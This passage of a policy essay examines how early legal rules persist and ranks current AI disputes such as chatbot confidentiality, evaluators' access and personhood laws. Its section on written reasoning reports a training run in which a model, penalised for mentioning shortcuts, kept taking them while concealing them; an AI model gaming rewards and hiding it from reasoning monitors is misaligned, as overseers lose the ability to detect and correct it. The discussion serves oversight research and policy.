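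They won by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc* (2018). Kennedy wrote the opinion. In 1992 he, Clarence Thomas and a third justice had voted to keep the rule only because it was precedent, but in 2018 Kennedy and Thomas voted to overturn it. The dissenters thought Congress should make the change, according to Manatt's *Justices Buck Precedent to Allow Sales Tax Collection From Remote Sellers*.

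Soon 45 states and the District of Columbia had laws taxing distant sales, the GAO told Congress. GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022) estimates that states collected about $30 billion from these sales in 2021. But sellers must now follow different thresholds and exemptions in each state, and by February 2025 nobody in Congress had introduced a bill to make them uniform.

### The Cambridge moratorium

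In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted five to four for a three-month halt. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the halt covered only experiments that needed the two strictest grades of containment under the NIH's guidelines. The council later extended it by three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*).

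The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience in biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions.

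The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The Cambridge City Council's text of the ordinance required each institution to write a manual of its procedures.

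The moratorium is a weak example of a reversal because the council had given it an end date. It better illustrates how officials can postpone a decision without making the delay permanent.

### What the three had in common

In each case a single body could end the rule by majority vote. The broadcasters, state governments and two leading universities that wanted the rules gone were also well placed to fight them. Visible harm was less consistent across the cases. States could put a dollar figure on their losses, and Harvard could point to experiments it was not allowed to do. But nobody could see the programmes that stations had decided not to make, so the FCC had to look for evidence.

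None of the three rules ended quietly, either. Dennis Patrick, who succeeded Fowler as FCC chairman, told Poynter (2025) that an aide warned him outside the meeting room he would have "hell to pay". This fits the idea that laws survive when people stop paying attention to them.

These conditions don't guarantee a reversal, though. The Supreme Court could have dropped the sales-tax rule in 1992, when states were already asking it to. Google could block third-party cookies in Chrome but has decided not to. How well an agency justifies its decision also matters. Judges deferred to the FCC, which had spent years building a record before it acted, but a court struck down the Agriculture Department's 2020 plant rule because officials had explained it badly.

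### Forgotten disputes

Picking three reversals and looking for what they share is unreliable, and so is doing the same with ten rules that lasted. People remember the quarrel over Zenith's wavelength because a new radio law followed, but they have forgotten thousands of others.

Suppose ten small early disputes produced lasting frameworks. If there were 50 small early disputes in all, one in five mattered, and every new one would be worth watching. If there were 5,000, only one in 500 mattered, and watching them all would mostly waste time. The histories of the ten would be the same in both cases, so adding more histories like them can't answer the objection that small disputes rarely matter.

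A similar doubt applies to courts. The legal scholar Eric Talley studied "precedential cascades", in which an early ruling can influence how a series of later judges decide similar cases. He concluded in 1999 that the conditions for a cascade are implausible in most cases (discussed in Solow-Niederman, 2024, *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*). Even the near-unanimity after *Zeran* doesn't prove that one occurred, because later judges may simply have found the reasoning convincing. The judge in the Prodigy case agreed with the earlier CompuServe ruling but reached the opposite result.

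The referendum study covered only ballot measures, and nobody has a comparable figure for obscure disputes, so the objection holds against claims about how often such disputes have lasting effects. It is much weaker against the claim that a particular decision had a particular effect, because the consequences of *Zeran* don't depend on how many other lawsuits people have forgotten.

### Whether the same rule would have come anyway

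Another objection is that larger interests would have produced the same rules whatever happened in the early disputes. The best example is radio, where governments everywhere took control of broadcasting frequencies. Twight's argument that Congress was already moving to regulate radio before the Oak Leaves ruling is also stronger than Hazlett's argument that it wasn't. The objection is less convincing where similar countries chose different rules, as Canada and the United States did on patents for animals.

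The sales-tax rule offers unusually direct evidence, because the justices themselves acknowledged in 1992 that their more recent cases might have led to a different result if the question had been new. The 1967 decision evidently affected their reasoning, and it may have changed the outcome.

A decision can matter a great deal even if it changes only when a rule takes effect. The states arguably had the larger interest and won in the end, but they waited half a century. Meanwhile, online retailers grew with a price advantage over local shops. By the GAO's 2017 estimate, a single year's delay cost state and local governments at least $8 billion.

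### Harmless persistence and avoidable error

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, but doubt that these effects often do much harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they point out that a choice may persist without being worse than the alternatives, as with driving on the left, or may turn out worse than an option that nobody could have recognised as better at the time. They count the result as an avoidable error only when people could have known about a better option and adopted it at a reasonable cost.

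Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think markets rarely stay locked in to an inferior technology, because anyone who would gain from a better one has a reason to help others switch. The maker of a superior keyboard, for example, could lend it out for free. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) disputes the standard example of lock-in, the survival of QWERTY. Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy study in which August Dvorak seems to have been involved, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

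Many early rules, such as the 14-day limit on embryo research, do look harmless in this sense. The sales-tax rule is more likely to have been an avoidable error. Kennedy pointed out that it required a company with one salesperson in every state to collect tax everywhere, but did not require this of a company with 500 salespeople in one place and a national website. Justice Byron White had already written in 1992 that physical presence was unrelated to the burdens on trade that supposedly justified the rule.

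Even so, the cost of the error is hard to estimate. Most of the money that states lost was not wasted, because it stayed with shoppers and sellers. The waste came from companies that avoided opening warehouses or shops where they otherwise would have. That waste has to be weighed against the cost of complying with dozens of different state systems since 2018, which is roughly what the justices had feared in 1992.

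Their reason for optimism is also weaker in law than in business. South Dakota could not pay the justices to adopt a better rule, and lobbying Congress, the nearest legal equivalent, had failed. Liebowitz and Margolis argue persuasively that a lasting rule need not be a bad one, but their case that bad legal rules will correct themselves is weaker.

### Acting early or waiting for cases

An error is avoidable only if someone could have known better in time, and knowing better is hardest when a technology is new. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

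In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes that legislators should usually wait. He argues that early statutes may lock in early designs and favour large companies that can afford to comply. General rules on fraud, negligence and contract already cover most of the harm a new technology can do, and judges can apply them once they know the facts.

Dickinson's main example is the CFAA, the 1986 anti-hacking law. In 1996 Congress extended it to nearly every computer connected to the internet. On a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy might then be breaking federal law, and the Supreme Court did not reject that reading until *Van Buren* in 2021. This is good evidence that early statutes age badly. But judges were interpreting the law case by case, as Dickinson recommends, and the appeals courts still disagreed for years.

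Dickinson's history also has a selection problem. He discusses panics that look foolish now, over printing, novels, comic books and lifts, but omits thalidomide, where caution prevented harm. In the early 1960s an American drug reviewer held up its approval, and the country avoided most of the birth defects that occurred elsewhere. He is right, though, that officials get the blame for a harmful drug they approve, while nobody can count the patients who died waiting for a good one. Restrictive rules may last longer than permissive ones because the people they harm are harder to identify.

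Relying on courts also introduces biases. Solow-Niederman examined 14 early generative AI lawsuits and found that most were in one California district. Many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or companies. Privacy claims often fail because courts require a more concrete injury. An unusual case can also set the pattern for later ones. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, filed in 2020, is about a legal search engine trained on short case summaries, but it could influence whether companies may train chatbots on almost anything and which claims they settle.

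She suggests making it easier for other kinds of people to sue, and having judges keep their first rulings narrow. The trial judge in the Ross case did something like the second in 2025, when he ruled against the company but noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, are more comfortable with letting courts lead, because case law can change gradually as the technology does. They cite a suit over hiring software that screened out older applicants, and conclude from it that employers remain responsible for their AI. But the case ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled that they do.

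Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, objects that waiting has already favoured the AI companies. It was clear by late 2022 that courts would have to decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal. By May 2026 copyright owners had filed about 105 lawsuits against AI companies, and the *New York Times* case against OpenAI had more than 1,300 docket entries and was nowhere near resolved. Meanwhile, four technology companies planned to spend about as much on AI in one year as Sweden's whole economy produces. Judges, he argues, will be reluctant to make that investment worthless.

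Judges sometimes rule against people who have relied on an old rule, as in *Wayfair* and in the *Myriad* case on gene patents. But neither ruling threatened to shut down an industry. *Wayfair* only made sellers collect a tax their customers already owed. Wilf-Townsend is probably right about copyright, though he admits that delay can hurt companies in other areas. Some may avoid using AI in health care, for example, until they know who is liable for its mistakes.

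Both sides worry about mistakes that are hard to undo. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is close to what the Cambridge council did. The judges who upheld the end of the fairness doctrine quoted a colleague's remark that "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings". That is a good argument for trying out a rule, provided someone can still withdraw it. But a rule that officials can easily withdraw gives less protection to the people it is meant to help. When the fairness doctrine ended in 1987, broadcasters benefited and groups that wanted airtime lost out.

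### What a fair test would need

To find out how often small early disputes matter, researchers would need a list of them compiled without knowledge of how they turned out. They could take every question the Copyright Office recorded as doubtful in 1964, for example, or every proposal on the www-talk mailing list in 1994. Before looking up what happened, they would judge how small each one was from documents of the time and decide what counts as a lasting framework.

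The list would have to be long. If one dispute in 50 produces a lasting rule, a sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). A list of several hundred would be safer. Researchers would also need a comparison, such as another country that decided the same question differently, to separate the effect of the decision from what would have happened anyway.

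People can still list early decisions about AI before their results are known. Solow-Niederman's list of 14 lawsuits is a small start, because she chose them by a fixed date, 1 October 2023, when courts had decided very little. But a list of lawsuits would miss decisions that nobody challenges in court, like the Copyright Office's decision in 1964 to accept software for registration.

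## How to pick out the AI disputes and defaults that deserve attention now

Nobody can follow every early dispute about AI, and most of them will probably have no lasting effect. Officials, lawyers and charities have to choose which ones to follow before anyone knows how they will turn out.

### Seven questions

The earlier cases suggest seven questions to ask about a dispute or a default. Four are about how long the outcome would last. If the dispute is the first of its kind, later judges and officials may have nothing else to follow. Short wording is easy to copy, as the figure of 10^26 operations was. An outcome also lasts longer if companies make investments that depend on it, as advertisers did with cookies, and if only a legislature or a higher court can reverse it.

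It also matters whether the activity in dispute will grow. The 1967 rule on mail-order taxes mattered much more once people shopped online. Two other useful questions are whether the dispute is getting little attention and whether effort can still change the result. A few thoughtful comments can sway a small standards group, but they will hardly affect a lawsuit on which both sides have spent millions.

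Only the question about attention is based on measurement. Freitas-Groff found that referendum policies with less news coverage beforehand persisted more. The other six questions come from case histories, mostly of decisions that lasted. A dispute that does well on all seven is more likely than most to matter, but it may still have no lasting effect.

### A rough estimate

Suppose a group has a 5 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a dispute. If it succeeds, the better rule is 40 percentage points more likely to be in force over the next 20 years. On average, the group's effort then produces:

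0.05 × 0.40 × 20 = 0.4 extra years of the better rule

The last step is to multiply by the better rule's annual value. If that is $10 million, the effort is worth $4 million.

Only the 40-point effect is based on data, which come from Freitas-Groff's referendum study. The effect is larger in the first years, so 40 is a cautious average for the whole period, but it may not hold for a court ruling or a company's policy. The 5 per cent chance, the 20-year period and usually the yearly stakes are guesses. With a chance of 1 to 15 per cent, an effect of 20 to 60 points and a period of 10 to 40 years, the answer ranges from 0.02 to 3.6 years. The calculation is therefore better for comparing disputes than for estimating the value of a single one.

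It also assumes that the group knows which rule is better. If the group is right three times in four, and a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the benefit halves to 0.2 years (0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4).

### Whether conversations with AI are confidential

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a lawyer or a doctor, and American courts have begun to decide who else may read those conversations. The first large dispute was a side issue in the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered chats users had deleted, which the company normally erases within 30 days, but not chats from Enterprise and Edu customers. The duty ended on 26 September 2025,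 though Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

The newspaper also wanted to read some of the conversations. It first asked for 1.4 billion, and the magistrate ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed, as eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the magistrate relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in a different case. OpenAI argued that a rival's choice was not a precedent, but it lost its appeal to the district judge in January 2026.

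Six weeks later another New York judge cited the January ruling in a criminal case. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work on his defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged, which would have kept prosecutors from reading them. The judge rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), calling the issue a "question of first impression nationwide".

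Judge Rakoff's simplest reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. But Rakoff also held that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) accept the result but think Judge Rakoff should have stopped at his first reason. Many online document services have similar privacy terms, so his reasoning could also expose notes that a client writes in one of them. They cite a 2024 appeals ruling that Google's terms of service did not end a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his email. They also worry about clients who use AI because they can't afford human translators or accountants. An article from the NDNY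 Federal Court Bar Association defends the ruling on the ground that generative AI functions as an interlocutor. The distinction is reasonable, but Rakoff did not need it to decide the case.

On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who was suing without a lawyer. According to the law firm Proskauer, the judge reasoned that such programs are "tools, not persons", so using one had not disclosed anything to her opponent. The two results are compatible, because the woman was acting as her own lawyer, but the judges disagreed about what a chatbot is. Six months later, the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity used almost the same words as the Michigan judge.

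These trial rulings do not bind other courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that Rakoff left open, such as whether privilege covers a private AI tool or a client who uses AI on a lawyer's instructions. Arizona's *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have settled much of this with one sentence that made a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would be. According to News From The States, its sponsor thought AI changes too fast for the legislature and wanted courts to work out the details. The bill passed the House but died in June after a Senate committee held it (BillTrack50, 2026).

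AI companies could change part of the answer by rewording their privacy policies, because Rakoff relied on the wording of one. Attention is also rising. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report on the growing number of Americans whose chats have become public in court.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders can check an AI company's safety claims only if the company gives them access. The evaluation group METR has been working out the terms of that access one review at a time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full draft and the redacted public version. For a later report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic,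 Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from a few noted exceptions, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

The autumn reviews went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of unpaid work at Anthropic, including about fifteen staff interviews. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, and let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern.

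The redactions limited what readers could learn. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewing another part of the report in October, METR said that examples withheld from the public had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

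METR's right to say what is missing is therefore valuable, and it depends on an agreement with the company. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised in November 2026 to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The phrase is easy to copy into a law, but it does not specify who decides what is appropriate or what a tester may publish. Few people outside the field follow these terms, and evaluators, companies and legislators can still change them.

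### Leaving written reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes an accidental test of this. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

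One training run is limited evidence, though the change was large and in the direction researchers had feared. The practice is also hard to follow consistently. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes this in *Anthropic Risk Report* as happening "quite a lot".

Like robots.txt, this convention is voluntary, and it could weaken if following it puts companies at a disadvantage. A company that got better results by grading the reasoning would be tempted to do so, and outsiders might not find out. The convention would also lose its purpose if future models did most of their reasoning without writing it down.

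### Utah's prescribing pilot

Since October 2026, Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe for new acne patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

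A hundred patients are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system made a serious error with one patient in a hundred, it would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first hundred without one (0.99 to the power of 100). Even 500 patients without an error would be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much less so if another state copied the same numbers for drugs with dangerous side effects.

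The pilot will produce evidence while it is still small, so it will be easier to correct than most early rules. The best time to influence it is before other states or companies treat 100 and 500 as the normal figures. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 medicines, so this use of AI is likely to grow.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, as companies do. Idaho passed a law denying this status to AI in 2022, and North Dakota and Utah did the same in 2023 and 2024. Legislators apparently had nature in mind as much as AI, since Idaho's one-sentence law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather.

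The laws are easy to copy, and lawmakers in other states have proposed similar ones. So far they have prevented very little, because no American court was about to make an AI system a legal person. They may also leave gaps, since the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law might let software control a company with no human members.

A legislature can repeal these laws by an ordinary vote, but only if someone wants them repealed. If people come to think that some AI systems have interests of their own, a ban from 2022 could make it harder to raise those interests in court. For now, the laws support the sensible principle that companies should not be able to blame their software, as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

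### A dispute that needs less help

Copyright in training data involves far more money than most of these disputes, but many people are already working on it. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) collects 500 court and agency cases about AI from 39 countries and other jurisdictions. Among these, intellectual property disputes rose from fewer than five a year before 2022 to 27 in 2024.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled largely in favour of Anthropic and Meta under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. OpenAI overstates these rulings when it presents them as confirmation that training is lawful. One judge did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the other stressed that the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments. In the *New York Times* case, the judge dismissed further claims in August 2026, and in October OpenAI's supporters,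 including librarians and economists, filed briefs on fair use.

Other courts and probably Congress will return to the copyright question whatever one trial court decides. An outsider might have a 0.1 per cent chance of changing a particular ruling, which might then raise the chance of the better eventual rule by 10 percentage points. Over 20 years, that is an expected gain of 0.002 years under the better rule, 1/200 of the gain in the first example. If the better copyright rule were worth 200 times as much a year, the two efforts would be equally worthwhile, so prominence alone is not a reason to ignore a dispute.

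The procedural orders in a famous lawsuit may deserve more attention than its main question. The *New York Times* case, for example, supplied an argument against the privacy of Heppner's chats, which hardly anyone following the case for its effect on copyright would have expected.

### Ranking the five

The figures in this table are illustrative guesses. The yearly stakes are on a relative scale, and each row's score is the product of its first four numbers.

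| Matter | Chance of changing it | Effect on later rule | Years | Yearly stakes | Score | Score if only five years count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' terms | 5% | 40 points | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Confidential conversations | 3% | 40 points | 20 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Written reasoning | 5% | 20 points | 5 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Utah's pilot | 10% | 20 points | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Personhood laws | 5% | 40 points | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

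The terms for outside evaluators come first because they can still change, get little attention and affect how much anyone outside a company can know about its most powerful models. Confidentiality affects far more people, but lawyers on both sides are already working on it. Models' written reasoning has the highest stakes because developers rely on it to notice dangerous behaviour, but a company can quietly drop the practice, and more capable models may not need it.

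The ranking depends on the number of years assumed. If rules made now stop mattering after five years, written reasoning ties with evaluators' terms, and confidentiality scores far below both. If models keep writing out their reasoning for 15 years instead of five, that practice scores 3.0 and ranks first.

The personhood laws rank last only because their stakes are so low now. The stakes would have to rise tenfold for the laws to rank as high as the evaluators' terms, which could happen if AI systems start to hold assets or if people take AI welfare seriously.

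Federal action could also make work on state rules less valuable. Baker Botts (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House letter opposing a transparency bill in Utah. But that pressure mainly targets laws that restrict AI companies, so it is less of a threat to a pilot that gives one of them permission.

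### How long today's choices could matter

Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California's governor, use the internet's security problems to argue for good early choices. The internet's early protocols were designed for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers in the 1970s were already warning about computer crime. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, lost control of a program he had released to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. Morris became the first person convicted under the CFAA, the law that Amazon later used against Perplexity. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the internet's weaknesses were locked in by the time it was a commercial network.

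This history is good evidence that technical designs are hard to change later. It is weaker evidence that an early law would have helped, because it does not identify a rule that would have made the internet secure without slowing its growth. Its cost figures are also hard to reconcile. It puts the annual damage to the United States in the "millions of dollars", but also cites consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

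The philosopher William MacAskill thinks some choices made this century could affect civilisation for as long as it lasts. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he answers the objection that the effects of anything short of human extinction eventually fade. Past regimes ended partly because their leaders died, made mistakes or met stronger rivals. AI as capable as people at nearly everything could remove these causes of change. A dominant government could train such a system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and keep copies of the original to check later versions against.

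The government would not need that much power at first. If it could secure ten years in office, then use them to secure another 20 and those to secure 40, it would reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether several such systems with conflicting values would keep competing, and so keep changing. MacAskill's partial answer is that defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge anyone else.

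His argument can make the estimate depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If a rule could last a million years, even a one-in-a-million chance of changing it would produce the same 0.4 extra years (0.000001 × 0.40 × 1,000,000). MacAskill also requires an effect to be predictably good or bad, which is hard to show for a clause about redactions. His mechanisms concern who holds power and what they value, so they give no reason to expect Utah's acne rules to last for centuries. But they strengthen the case for working on evaluators' terms and written reasoning, which could help people notice a dangerous system before it controls anything.

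Others expect today's rules to be obsolete very soon. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

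This is a strong objection to spending years on a compute threshold or a list of acne treatments. It is weaker against rules about who may inspect a laboratory or what a company must disclose, because these do not depend on a particular kind of model. Fast progress would also leave less time to write new rules, so officials would have to rely on the rules already in force. A practice that lasts only two years could matter a lot if those are the years when companies automate AI research. MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three, which leaves a large chance that it does not, so it makes sense to prepare for both.

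### Keeping the answers open to revision

An expiry date ends a rule unless someone renews it. It is the strongest remedy against rules that last because everyone has forgotten them, but it can also end a useful protection that nobody remembers to renew. Utah's pilot is a good candidate for one, because the company wants to continue and would have to show its results to get an extension. A confidentiality law is not, since people talking to a chatbot need to know that the protection will still exist if someone sues them years later.

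A review clause keeps a rule in force while someone reconsiders it, which is safer for people who depend on the rule. But a review that produces only advice, like California's review of compute thresholds, may change nothing. Any law on outside testing should name an official who can revise the terms of access, because neither companies nor evaluators yet know which terms work.

Judges can keep a question open by deciding only what the case requires. If Rakoff had relied only on the fact that Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner would still have lost, and the next judge would have had no ruling on privacy policies to follow. But people then wait longer for an answer, and only those who can afford a lawsuit get one.

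The easiest remedy is to record why a rule exists and what evidence would justify changing it. Biden's executive order did not do this for its figure of 10^26. Google's account of its training accident, by contrast, gives other developers a reason not to interfere with written reasoning. But recorded reasons can also make a rule harder to change, as the Agriculture Department found when a judge cited its own earlier concerns in ruling against its 2020 plant rule.

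It would help if evaluators' terms combined a record of redactions with a date when they expire. METR already discloses when a company has redacted important evidence. The company could also agree to release that evidence after, say, two years, unless it can show that publication would still do harm. Information that would help a rival in 2026 will probably be of little use to one in 2028, and outsiders could then check whether METR's conclusions were right.
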